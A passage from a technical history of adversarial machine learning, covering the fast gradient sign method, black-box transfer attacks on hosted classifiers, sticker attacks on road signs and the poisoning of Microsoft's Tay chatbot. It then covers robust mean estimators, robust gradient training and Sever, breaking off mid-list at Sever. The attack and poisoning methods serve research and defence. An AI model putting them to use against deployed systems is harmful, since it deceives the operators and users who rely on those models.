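L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The last term has the same form as the change in a linear classifier's margin, with the gradient in place of the weights. If the adversary may change each input number by at most ρ, the worst perturbation therefore raises it by ρ where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ρ where the gradient is negative:

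δ = ρ · sign(∇L).

The result is exact for linear classifiers with two classes and approximate for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient per image, which ordinary software for training networks can compute.

They tested the method on MNIST with ρ = 0.25. A linear classifier for the ten digits misclassified 99.9 percent of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 79.3 percent. A maxout network, a deep network built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4 percent, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, another maxout network had an error rate of 87.15 percent at ρ = 0.1.

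The perturbations in the MNIST experiments are easy to see, since they change every pixel by 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits. For GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, they show an example in which ρ = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label.

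### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in improbable pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear, so small changes across their many inputs can add up to a large change in output.

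Consider a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel, which makes 150,528 inputs. Suppose a linear classifier gives every input a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the adversary may change each input by ρ = 1/255, one step of an 8-bit scale. A single change shifts the score by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. If the adversary matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, all the shifts point the same way and add up to

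150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

With random signs, most of the shifts cancel. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388 here:

388 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

In logistic regression, the score is the logarithm of the odds. If the classifier is 95 percent confident in the correct label, the aligned perturbation cuts that confidence to about 5 percent, while a typical random perturbation of the same size leaves it at 95 percent, rounded to the nearest whole number.

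The argument holds only if the weights do not shrink too fast as inputs are added. If each weight were inversely proportional to the number of inputs, the total shift would stay the same in any dimension. The effect also matters only if the shift exceeds the margins of real examples, which has to be measured. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect for logistic regression on the digits 3 and 7. The error was 1.6 percent without the attack and rose to 99 percent with ρ = 0.25.

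Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose units that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues altered one image of a 4 by increasing amounts in the direction of the attack and found that the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines. The wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which suggests that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than tiny pockets. Broad regions would also explain transfer, since a perturbation in roughly the right direction could fool a second model that has learned similar weights. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they assigned it the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time.

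A radial basis function network is much less linear, since it is confident only near particular points. When it and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong label 54.3 percent of the time. It still misclassified 55.4 percent of the adversarial examples made against it, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 percent. Such networks generalise poorly to new data.

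Some obvious remedies also failed. Averaging twelve maxout networks left an error of 91.1 percent against an attack on the whole group. Training on randomly perturbed digits left an error of 86 to 90 percent, as expected, because random signs tend to cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that linearity does not account for every mistake that transfers. It explains the success of the one-step attack well, but explains less completely why networks fail in general.

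### Attacks on commercial services and physical objects

The experiments of 2013 and 2014 mostly assumed that the attacker could see inside the model. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues dropped this assumption when they attacked classifiers hosted by outside companies. The attacker could submit images and see only the predicted labels, without knowing what kind of model produced them. The attacker used these labels to train a substitute model, designed adversarial examples against it, and relied on the examples transferring to the hosted classifier. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), an article about this research, names the companies as MetaMind, Amazon and Google.

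Jha's lecture reports that a model hosted by a deep learning service misclassified 84.24 percent of the adversarial examples after 6,400 queries. The rate was 96.19 percent after 800 queries for a service that used logistic regression, and 97.72 percent after 2,000 for a third service, whose method was unknown. The services were commercial, but the models were trained on MNIST digits for the experiment, so no product was at risk. Digits are also easy to attack. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* reports that MNIST transfer rates between pairs of model types, such as decision trees and deep networks, range from under 1 percent to 100 percent.

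It was also unclear whether adversarial examples would work outside a computer, where the attacker does not control the exact pixels. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues showed that an attacker can alter a physical image before a camera records it and still change the classifier's answer. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, a personal essay, describes how its writer first thought adversarial examples cute but not useful, because the early ones required exact control of pixels and access to the network. The writer's view changed with later variants that still worked after being printed and photographed, and others that used stickers on a stop sign.

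Jha cites 2017 work by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues to argue that real attacks will not stay within a limit on a norm. Stickers on a road sign change a few patches a great deal and leave the rest alone. Misreading a sign also does not necessarily cause an accident. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* notes that a self-driving car might have a fail-safe, such as a map of known stop signs.

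### Models that learn from strangers

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to young people on Twitter, and shut it down after 16 hours because it began posting racist and offensive comments. Biggio and Roli treat this as a case of poisoning. Tay imitated the people it talked to, and Microsoft had given it no way to recognise users who meant to mislead it. Biggio and Roli also mention that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab was accused of planting false examples on the website VirusTotal to mislead competing products. Kaspersky denied the accusation.

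Jha uses Tay to illustrate poisoning, and calls training data from users "a huge security hole". Spam filters had the same weakness before 2016, because they had always learned from mail that strangers sent. Before 2010, Blaine Nelson and colleagues had shown that spam full of ordinary words can cause a filter trained on it to block legitimate messages.

By 2018, though, many products depended on a few large public datasets. Engineers commonly reused networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in their own systems. Biggio and Roli warn that anyone who poisoned such a dataset could affect all the systems that relied on it at once. This was a prediction, and they describe earlier attempts to poison deep networks as preliminary. Backdoors and poisoned web data became major topics only later.

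### The prospect of guarantees

In a lecture slide headed "Adversarial Learning is not new!!", Jha recalls Daniel Lowd's work on spam in the summer of 2004. He adds that since then machine learning had revived and brought new problems, and researchers were developing many new theoretical techniques, including high-dimensional robust statistics and robust optimisation.

For poisoning, Jha recommends work that followed the fast, robust estimators of 2016. For evasion, the lecture presents training as minimising the robust risk, with an attack algorithm approximating the inner maximum. Jha also calls for defences with certificates. Such proofs had strong appeal by then because researchers had proposed many defences supported by experiments, and others had broken most of those they examined.

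*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* explains why testing cannot show that a system is secure. Finding n inputs that make a system fail proves that at least n such inputs exist, but security requires knowing that at most n exist. In 2018 the article described several effective attacks and few strong defences against evasion, and left open whether defenders would ever gain the advantage. Jha wrote that the "jury is still out" on theoretical explanations of why adversarial examples exist.

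### How much the field grew, and why

In a July 2018 version of their survey, Biggio and Roli count more than 150 papers on the subject in two years on a single preprint server. By November 2019, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's reading list for newcomers (Carlini 2018) also linked to a fuller list of over 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. The fuller list held 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda has continued it with an automatic classifier, which had selected another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

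The counts use different criteria, and many of the newest papers describe attacks on language models. Machine learning research as a whole also grew, and none of these sources compares the two growth rates. Adversarial machine learning clearly became many times larger, but its share of all machine learning research may have grown much less.

The best-documented cause of the revival is the fragility of accurate deep networks. Biggio and Roli, who had reason to play down the discovery by Szegedy and colleagues, write that it raised enormous interest among computer vision and security researchers. There is also direct evidence for the effect of faster attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the earlier method needed so much computation that it was hard to experiment with adversarial training, and that their method made it practical. They used it to cut a maxout network's error on one-step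 adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent.

Jha's testimony supports the view that new theory contributed to the revival, but the theory came too late to explain why the field took off. The estimators dated from 2016 and the work on robust training of deep networks mostly from 2017, so they can explain only why people stayed in the field or joined late. The field was still small when the theory appeared. In *Reflections towards evaluating the robustness*, Carlini recalls that there were few earlier papers to compare with a 2016 paper about attacks, and that security researchers mostly knew little about the subject.

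Attacks on commercial services and road signs plausibly contributed to the revival, since they answered an obvious objection to the early work, but the essay about stickers and printed images is one reader's recollection. The case that Tay contributed is weaker still because, although lecturers used it as an example, most of the research that followed concerned evasion, which Tay did not involve.

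### Did the field begin in 2014?

Many later papers treat the discovery by Szegedy and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2014, as the start of the field. Biggio and Roli call this the primary misconception about the field. They point to the spam research of 2004, a workshop in 2007 and an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security that held its tenth meeting in 2017. In their view, researchers on deep networks independently rediscovered much that was already known.

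Several methods used on deep networks had precedents in earlier work. Training on simulated attacks closely resembles what Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues did for spam filters in 2004. Around 2017, it became standard to attack deep networks by taking repeated gradient steps and returning to the permitted region after each one. Biggio and colleagues had used the same scheme in 2013. The formula behind the fast gradient sign method was already implicit in robust optimisation, at least for linear classifiers.

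Credit for transfer is harder to assign. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* credits Szegedy and colleagues, while Biggio and Roli claim it for the PDF experiment. The PDF experiment came first and showed transfer between models trained on different data, but the substitute was always the same type of model as its target. Szegedy and colleagues showed transfer between networks with different layers, and between linear classifiers and deep networks. Biggio and Roli also overstate what the 2013 paper did when they say it contained the first adversarial digits against nonlinear algorithms. Its digit experiment attacked a linear support vector machine, and the nonlinear models it attacked were PDF detectors.

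Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show that a change too small for people to notice could make the best available image classifiers misclassify an image. No result on spam filters had implied this discovery about deep networks, but most of the methods for studying it had precedents.

The two groups of 2013 also posed different problems. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, which measures how sensitive a network is. Biggio and colleagues limited how much the attacker could change the input and looked for the most damaging change within that limit. Biggio and Roli argue that a security test needs the second approach, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. Robust training and many certificates rely on the robust risk, which also sets a fixed limit on the change.

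## 2016: a fast robust estimate of the mean in high dimensions

In 2016 two groups of computer scientists independently found fast algorithms for estimating the mean of high-dimensional data when an adversary has corrupted a fixed share of the sample. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) reports that the error of every earlier efficient algorithm grew polynomially with the dimension d, so the share of outliers it could tolerate shrank towards zero as d rose. With enough samples, the error of the paper's algorithms depends only on the corruption fraction ε.

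Suppose each sample is a list of d = 10,000 numbers, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100 image. A fraction ε = 0.1 of the samples are outliers, and the inliers come from a Gaussian with an unknown mean μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The error of an estimate is its ordinary (ℓ2) distance from μ. Without outliers, the average of n samples has an error of about √(d/n), which is 0.1 for a million samples.

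### Why medians and pruning fail

The most obvious robust estimator is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each of the 10,000 numbers separately. One-sided outliers shift a one-dimensional median by about 0.14 when ε = 0.1. The adversary can cause this shift in every coordinate by placing all the outliers at the point that exceeds μ by 1 in each coordinate. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total error is then 0.14 × √10,000 = 14. The ordinary mean does better against these outliers, because each of its coordinates moves by only 0.1, for a total error of 10. However, the adversary could make the mean's error far larger by moving the outliers further away.

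The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples. Every sample pulls on it with the same strength, however far away it lies, which limits the effect of extreme outliers. But the outliers all pull in the same direction, while the inliers' pulls mostly cancel because they lie about 100 from μ in nearly random directions. Once the estimate has moved a distance s, the inliers pull it back with an average strength of about s/100 each. The pulls balance when 0.9 × s/100 = 0.1, so the estimate moves by about 11. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the worst-case errors of both medians are at least of order ε√d, even with unlimited data.

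Tukey's median avoids this growth, but it is NP-hard to compute in general. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, add that the known heuristics for approximating it become much less accurate as the dimension rises. They quote Huber, who doubted in 1997 that any of the recently proposed robust methods could handle even a medium-sized regression problem, with about 2,000 rows and 50 columns of data.

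Deleting samples that lie suspiciously far away doesn't solve the problem either. In 10,000 dimensions, almost every inlier is at a distance between 98 and 102 from μ, because its squared distance is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1. The outliers in the example are √10,000 = 100 away, so any distance rule that deleted them would delete most of the inliers too. The adversary can also scatter the outliers slightly, so that they can't be spotted by all being at the same point. Together, the outliers still shift the mean by 0.1 × 100 = 10.

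Outliers at the same distance do almost no harm if they lie in random directions. Suppose a sample of 100,000 contains 10,000 outliers, each 100 from μ in a random direction. Their average is only about 100/√10,000 = 1 from μ, so they shift the overall mean by about 0.1, which is less than the ordinary sampling error of about 0.3. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that an estimator doesn't have to tell such outliers from inliers, which may be impossible. It only has to deal with outliers that lie in roughly the same direction from μ.

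### A shift in the mean inflates the variance

Outliers that are off in the same direction stretch the data along it. Let v be the unit vector that points from μ towards the outliers in the example. Along v, the inliers have a variance of 1, and the outliers sit 100 away from the inliers' mean. The variance of two groups together is the weighted average of their own variances, plus a term for the gap between their means:

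(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 0 + ε(1 − ε) × 100² = 0.9 + 900 ≈ 901.

The variance along v therefore rises from 1 to about 901, although no sample is unusually far from μ.

The same trade holds in general. Suppose the outliers shift the mean by Δ in some direction. Since they are only a fraction ε of the sample, they must lie Δ/ε from μ on average in that direction. The average of some squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the outliers add at least

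ε × (Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε

to the average squared distance from μ. The variance is Δ² less than this, because it uses distances from the shifted sample mean, but the difference is minor when ε is small. In the example, Δ = 10 gives 1,000 − 100 = 900, as before. Conversely, if the excess variance is at most λ in every direction, the outliers can't have shifted the mean by much more than √(ελ).

Linear algebra can find the direction in which the data vary most without checking every direction separately. A dataset's covariance matrix encodes its variance in every direction. The matrix's top eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance, and its top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. Standard software computes both quickly. In 2009, Adam Klivans, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio had already used the top eigenvector to remove outliers when learning linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted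 data, but the error of their method still grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

### Stability

The calculation above takes for granted that the surviving inliers still have a variance of about 1. In the strong contamination model, the adversary also chooses which inliers to delete, and could delete the most extreme ones along v to make room for the variance that the outliers add. The proofs therefore need the clean sample to look normal after any such deletion. Diakonikolas and Kane call this condition stability. A clean sample is stable with tolerance η if, for every unit vector v and every subset that contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the samples,

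- the average of v·(x − μ) over the subset lies between −η and η, and
- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over the subset is within η²/ε of 1.

For a very large Gaussian sample and ε = 0.1, a tolerance η of 0.2 is enough. Deleting the lowest tenth of the samples along v raises their mean by 0.195. Deleting the tenth farthest from the mean in either direction lowers the average square from 1 to 0.62, and this change of 0.38 is within the 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4 that the condition allows. These figures don't depend on the dimension, but the number of samples needed for the condition to hold in all directions at once is on the order of d/ε², or a million in the example. For small ε, η is of order ε√log(1/ε).

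Stability leads to the central lemma. If the clean sample is stable and the top eigenvalue of the corrupted sample's covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ, then the mean μ̂ of the corrupted sample satisfies

‖μ̂ − μ‖ ≤ C(η + √(ελ)),

where C is a constant that does not depend on d. The proof splits the variance as before. Let D be the distance between the mean of the surviving inliers and the mean of the outliers. Along the line that joins them, the gap contributes ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance, and by stability the inliers contribute at least about 1 − η²/ε. The total is at most 1 + λ, so D is at most of order η/ε + √(λ/ε). The sample mean lies εD from the inliers' mean, which in turn lies within η of μ, and adding the two distances gives the bound.

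The top eigenvalue thus serves as a certificate for the sample mean, provided the clean sample was stable. An analyst who has only the corrupted sample can't check this condition, but it holds with high probability if the assumption about the clean distribution is correct.

### The filter

Diakonikolas and colleagues based two algorithms on this idea in 2016. The faster one, called the filter, works as follows:

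1. Delete any samples that are much too far away to be inliers.
2. Compute the mean μ̂ and the covariance matrix of the remaining samples, then the top eigenvector v and the top eigenvalue.
3. If the top eigenvalue exceeds 1 by no more than a set amount, of order ε log(1/ε), stop and return μ̂.
4. Otherwise, score each sample by its distance from the mean along v, which is |v·(x − μ̂)|.
5. Find a cutoff with several times as many samples beyond it as the clean distribution would put there, and delete all of those samples.
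6. Go back to step 2.

In the example, the sample mean lies 10 from μ along v, so the inliers score around 10 and the outliers score 90. The version of the filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2017 allows for a displaced mean by adding a slack of 3√(ελ), about 28 here, to the cutoff. A tenth of the sample lies beyond a cutoff of 35, where almost none would if the data were Gaussian. One pass therefore deletes all the outliers and no inliers.

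A more careful adversary might place the outliers only 3 standard deviations from μ along v. The mean then shifts by 0.3, and the variance along v rises to about 1.7. The outliers score 2.7, and about 1 percent of the inliers score at least as high. A cutoff just below 2.7 would remove those inliers along with every outlier. No cutoff along v can remove all the outliers without losing some inliers, so the filter has to choose one that removes more outliers than inliers.

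### Why it deletes more outliers than inliers

Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, for small enough ε, fewer than a third of the samples the filter deletes in any pass are inliers. They assume that the clean sample is stable and has Gaussian-like tails, meaning that for every t, at most a fraction e^(−t²/2) of the inliers lies beyond a cutoff that grows in proportion to t.

The proof first shows that a suitable cutoff exists. The variance along v is 1 + λ, and stability limits how much of it the inliers can supply, so the outliers must contribute at least λ/3. If, for every t, the share of the whole sample beyond the cutoff were at most 4e^(−t²/2), four times the limit for inliers, very few outliers could lie further out than a multiple of √log(1/ε). Since outliers make up at most a fraction ε of the sample, they could then add only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance. But the filter continues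 past step 3 only if λ is larger than a big multiple of ε log(1/ε), so this contribution would be less than λ/3. The share beyond the cutoff must therefore exceed 4e^(−t²/2) for some t.

The filter deletes the points beyond that cutoff. The inliers' tail is still bounded by e^(−t²/2), so inliers make up only about a quarter of the deleted points, and less than a third once the proof accounts for the slightly different sizes of the clean and corrupted samples.

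Every pass thus deletes more than twice as many outliers as inliers. There are at most εn outliers, so the filter loses fewer than εn/2 inliers in total. With a million samples and ε = 0.1, that is fewer than 50,000. Some outliers may remain when the filter stops, but the lemma guarantees that they move the mean by at most order ε√log(1/ε).

The first analysis of the filter required many more samples than necessary. In 2017 Diakonikolas and colleagues reduced the requirement to about d/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best possible. They did this mainly by weakening the condition on the clean sample's tails. Their bound on the number of passes is proportional to d, again apart from logarithmic factors, but Diakonikolas and Kane report that randomised versions typically needed only a few passes on real datasets.

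### When the tails are unknown

Step 5 requires knowing how fast the tails of the clean distribution fall off. If an analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, there is no tail bound for the outliers to violate. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a randomised filter for such cases. It gives each of the εn samples furthest from the mean along v a score equal to its squared distance, and gives all other samples a score of zero. It then draws a random number between zero and the highest score and deletes every sample that scores at least that much. A sample's chance of deletion is therefore proportional to its score.

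As long as the variance along v is clearly too large, the inliers account for at most half of the total score, so on average the filter deletes at least as many outliers as inliers. An unlucky draw can still delete mostly inliers, so the proof tracks the number of missing inliers plus the number of remaining outliers. This sum starts at no more than 2εn and never rises on average. Since it also can't be negative, the probability that it ever exceeds three times its starting value is at most 1/3. So with probability at least 2/3, enough inliers survive throughout for the lemma to apply.

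Another variant lowers the weight of each sample in proportion to its score instead of deleting samples at random. It is deterministic but may need as many as εn passes, so Diakonikolas and Kane expect the random cutoff to be faster in practice.

### Weights, hyperplanes and halving the dimension

The other algorithm that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2016 gives each sample xᵢ a weight wᵢ and returns the weighted mean. The weights add up to 1 and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), so the algorithm can disregard at most a fraction ε of the sample. It looks for weights such that

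‖Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ − I‖ is small,

where I is the identity matrix and the norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue. In words, the weighted average squared distance from μ has to be close to 1 in every direction. The weights that satisfy this condition form a convex set, and all of them give a good estimate. Unfortunately, the condition involves μ, which is the quantity the algorithm is supposed to find.

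The algorithm can still locate the set. Suppose the current weights produce too large a variance, 1 + λ, along some direction v. With v and the current weighted mean held fixed, the weighted average squared distance from that mean along v is a linear function of the weights. It equals 1 + λ at the current weights and is smaller at the ideal weights, which are equal on all surviving inliers and zero on the outliers. It is smaller there because, by the lemma, the current mean is off by at most order √(ελ), which adds only order ελ to the inliers' normal variance. A hyperplane therefore separates the current weights from the ideal ones. The ellipsoid method, a standard convex optimisation technique, uses a series of such hyperplanes to close in on acceptable weights. This approach needs no assumption beyond stability, but it is slow.

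Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala published a different algorithm in the same year. It also begins by deleting extreme outliers, after which the variances in all d directions add up to little more than d. Because of stability, no direction has much less than its normal variance, so at least half of the eigenvectors must have variance close to 1. The sample mean is accurate in the space these eigenvectors span, for the same reason as in the lemma. The algorithm keeps that part of the mean, projects the data onto the other d/2 dimensions and repeats the procedure there.

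When d = 10,000, about 13 rounds of halving leave a single dimension. The errors from different rounds are orthogonal, so the total error grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Diakonikolas and Kane give the error for Gaussian data with added outliers as order ε√log(1/ε) × √log d. When d = 10,000, √log d is about 3, whereas √d is 100. Lai, Rao and Vempala's results covered more general distributions than those of Diakonikolas and colleagues, whose guarantees were stronger for Gaussians.

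Real data rarely have the same known variance in every direction, so both groups also estimated the covariance matrix. Each entry of this matrix is itself an average of products of two coordinates. Outliers that distort these averages must inflate the variance of some quadratic function of the data, just as outliers that shift the mean inflate the variance along a line. The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore searches for a quadratic function that varies too much and deletes the samples with extreme values of it. With a good estimate of the covariance, an analyst can rescale the data so that the variance is about 1 in every direction, and then estimate the mean. However, the guarantee requires about d²/ε² samples, or ten billion when d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1.

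### Errors that more data cannot remove

The smallest achievable error depends on what the analyst can assume about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane give the following limits, omitting constant factors. A subgaussian distribution has tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's.

| Clean data | Best possible error | Value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε | 0.01 |
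| Subgaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.1σ |

None of these errors shrinks as the sample grows, for the same reason that no number of tosses could determine the bias of the contaminated coin. If two clean distributions are within ε of each other in total variation distance, the adversary can make samples from them look alike. Any estimator is then off by at least half the distance between their means for at least one of them.

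The limits differ because weaker assumptions allow the two means to be further apart. Two Gaussians that differ by ε in total variation have means only about 2.5ε apart. A subgaussian distribution can have a fraction ε of its probability in one tail, about √log(1/ε) from the centre, which moves its mean by ε√log(1/ε). With only a bound on the variance, that fraction can lie as far away as σ/√ε. Suppose σ = 1 and 1 percent of the clean data lie 10 units to the right of everything else. These points add about 1 to the variance, which is just within the bound, and raise the mean by 0.1. An adversary with ε = 0.01 can delete them all, and the analyst can't tell whether the clean data included them.

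If the analyst assumes nothing about the clean data, the rare group could lie any distance away, and no estimator can give a guarantee, even with unlimited data and computing time.

The fast algorithms match the limits for subgaussian data and for data with bounded variance, up to constant factors. For Gaussian data in the strong contamination model, their error is ε√log(1/ε) instead of ε, about twice as large at ε = 0.01. A more elaborate filter from 2018 has error of order ε when the adversary can only add outliers.

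### How the filter performs in practice

The constants in the proof were far too cautious for practical use. In 2017 Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation often removed no outliers in realistic tests. The outliers at 3 standard deviations show how this can happen. Their score is 2.7, and the slack for the displaced mean takes up about 0.8 of it, which leaves at most 1.9 for t. The paper's rule requires more than a fraction 8e^(−t²/2) of the sample to lie beyond the cutoff. For t = 1.9 this fraction is 1.3, which is more than the entire sample.

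The practical version of the algorithm makes two changes. It measures distances along v from the median instead of the mean, because outliers affect the median less. It also adjusts the cutoff by trial and error until a pass deletes between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the sample. This adjustment is a heuristic, and the user has to supply ε.

The experiments on the mean used Gaussian data with 100 to 400 dimensions, ε = 0.1 and between 100,000 and 400,000 samples. They compared the filter with the ordinary mean, the deletion of distant points, the geometric median, the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala, and RANSAC, which makes estimates from random subsets and keeps the one that fits best. The benchmark was the mean of the inliers alone. The excess error of the ordinary mean, distance-based deletion, the geometric median and RANSAC grew with the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala's method did much better, and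 the filter did better still, with an error almost identical to the benchmark's.

The covariance experiments used ε = 0.05 and were limited to 100 dimensions because both methods that performed well need a lot of memory. In the higher dimensions, the filter's excess error was around 0.0001, while that of Lai, Rao and Vempala's method was between 0.1 and 2. The experiment with 100 dimensions used 20,000 samples, far fewer than the 4 million suggested by d²/ε², so the theoretical sample size seems larger than necessary here too. All the experiments ran on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory.

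The researchers drew the outliers in these tests from several distributions chosen in advance, and saw the same pattern with each. No adversary studied the tuned filter and designed outliers against it. The experiments are good evidence that the filter is accurate and fast, but weaker evidence that the practical version withstands a determined attack.

Another experiment used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. A well-known 2008 study had used principal component analysis to plot these data along their two directions of greatest variance, and the result looked strikingly like a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data and added a small share of outliers, which made the map unrecognisable. Deleting distant points did not restore the map, but the filter mostly did. Of the other methods they tried, only Lai, Rao and Vempala's produced a meaningful picture,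 and it was somewhat more skewed than the filter's. The pictures cannot be checked against a correct answer, so ranking them is partly a matter of judgement.

The filter also removed the data of some real people, especially those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues consider it reasonable for a robust algorithm to treat them as outliers. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the majority. But in many applications an analyst would want to keep a small group of unusual but genuine samples, and the filter cannot distinguish such a group from a small group of fakes.

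### Why simple descent methods work

Later algorithms mostly lower the weights of suspicious samples step by step instead of deleting them. In effect, they try to minimise the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix, with no weight above 1/(n − k), where k is slightly larger than the number of outliers. The problem isn't convex, because the covariance depends on the weighted mean, which changes with the weights. A descent method might therefore get stuck at a stationary point, where no small change in the weights lowers the eigenvalue, even though much better weights exist.

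In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (November 2026), Oliveira, Rico and Thompson explained precisely why this rarely matters. They build on two earlier results. Yu Cheng, Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues had shown that any approximate stationary point gives an accurate estimate of the mean. Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Jacob Steinhardt had shown that such points are also close to the global minimum if ε is below 1/3, but can be arbitrarily far from it otherwise.

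Oliveira and colleagues compare the problem with a hidden one that uses the true mean and covariance. Nobody can compute the hidden objective without already knowing the answer, but it is convex. It also rises steeply away from its minimum. If κ = k/n is the fraction of the sample that the weights can trim, and D is the distance from the weighted mean to that of the best weights, the objective exceeds its minimum by at least about

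((1 − κ)/κ) × D²,

once D is larger than the unavoidable statistical error. For κ = 0.1 the factor is 9, so a mean that is off by 10 costs at least about 900. This is the same trade between shift and variance that makes the filter work.

A descent method has to use the observable problem, so it measures distances from the wrong centre. This misdirects its steps, but the resulting error is at most about 2D². The steps lead towards good weights as long as (1 − κ)/κ > 2, that is, κ < 1/3.

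Under that condition, Oliveira and colleagues prove that four simple descent methods reach the best possible statistical accuracy, up to constant factors. Each method computes only one top eigenvector per step. The user must supply an upper estimate of the number of outliers, but not how heavy the tails of the clean data are. The result also requires a known covariance matrix, or the same variance in every direction. Otherwise the error includes an extra term of order √ε times the largest standard deviation, as it does for earlier methods of this kind.

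Their simulations used 500 Gaussian samples in 5 and 10 dimensions, and moved a fraction ε of the samples to a point 3 standard deviations from the mean. Three of the four methods were still far from converging after 1,000 steps with the step sizes from the theory. When those three used a more aggressive schedule, which the theory doesn't cover, all four came close to the mean of the inliers for ε up to 0.3, and broke down between 0.3 and 0.4. These dimensions are too low to test how the methods scale, but the breakdown agrees well with the predicted limit of 1/3. At ε = 0.45 and above, the descent methods found weights that gave a smaller top eigenvalue than the clean data has, yet the estimated mean was far off, so a small top eigenvalue no longer guarantees an accurate mean with that many outliers.

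## From 2017: robust training of models, and the limits of efficient algorithms

The fast estimators of 2016 estimate a mean from corrupted data, but most people who use machine learning want a trained model. Researchers soon built robust mean estimation into training. They also found evidence that no fast algorithm can reach some of the accuracy that is possible in principle.

### A gradient is a mean

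Gradient descent trains a model in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient of every example's loss with respect to the parameters θ, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. It then moves θ a short way against the average of these gradients:

θ ← θ − η · (1/n) Σ ∇L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ),

where η is the step size. (The evasion attacks of 2013 and 2014 used gradients with respect to the input instead.) A single corrupted example with a huge gradient can send θ anywhere. But the designer really wants the gradient of the risk, which is the mean of ∇L over the clean distribution. Estimating it from corrupted data is a robust mean problem in which the gradients are the data points.

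Two groups published training methods based on this idea in early 2018. In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) replaced the average with a robust mean at every step, using the algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala, which repeatedly halves the dimension.

A robust estimate of the gradient is never exact, so the proof has to show that the errors do not build up. It assumes that the risk curves upwards in every direction, which gives it a single minimum θ*. Each step then multiplies the distance to θ* by some factor κ below 1, while the error in the gradient adds at most some amount b. After t steps, the distance is at most

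κᵗ × (starting distance) + b/(1 − κ).

For example, with κ = 1/2, b = 0.1 and a starting distance of 10, θ is within 0.21 of the minimum after ten steps, and the guarantee never improves beyond 0.2. Under Huber's contamination with unlimited data, the final error is of order √(ε log d). The log d factor comes from the mean estimator, so a better estimator would remove it.

The factor κ stays below 1 only if ε is small enough. In linear regression with squared loss, the gradient for one example is proportional to (θ·x − y)x, so the further θ is from θ*, the more the gradients vary and the less accurate the robust estimate of their mean becomes. The largest ε that the theorem allows for regression shrinks in proportion to 1/log d. In simulations with too many outliers, the parameters stayed at their starting values.

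Prasad and colleagues also used their method to reconstruct faces. They took photographs of 38 people and hid up to 28 percent of the pixels in each behind ten randomly placed square blocks. They then fitted each picture as a combination of 20 standard face images, treating each pixel as a training example. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for ordinary least squares and 0.13 for the best competing method. The best possible fit with those 20 images had an error of 0.05. Because the block positions were random, the experiment tests tolerance to accidental damage rather than to a deliberate attack.

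### Sever: train, filter, retrain

The method of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, leaves the training software alone and looks for outliers only after training has finished:

1. Train the model on the current data in the usual way.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
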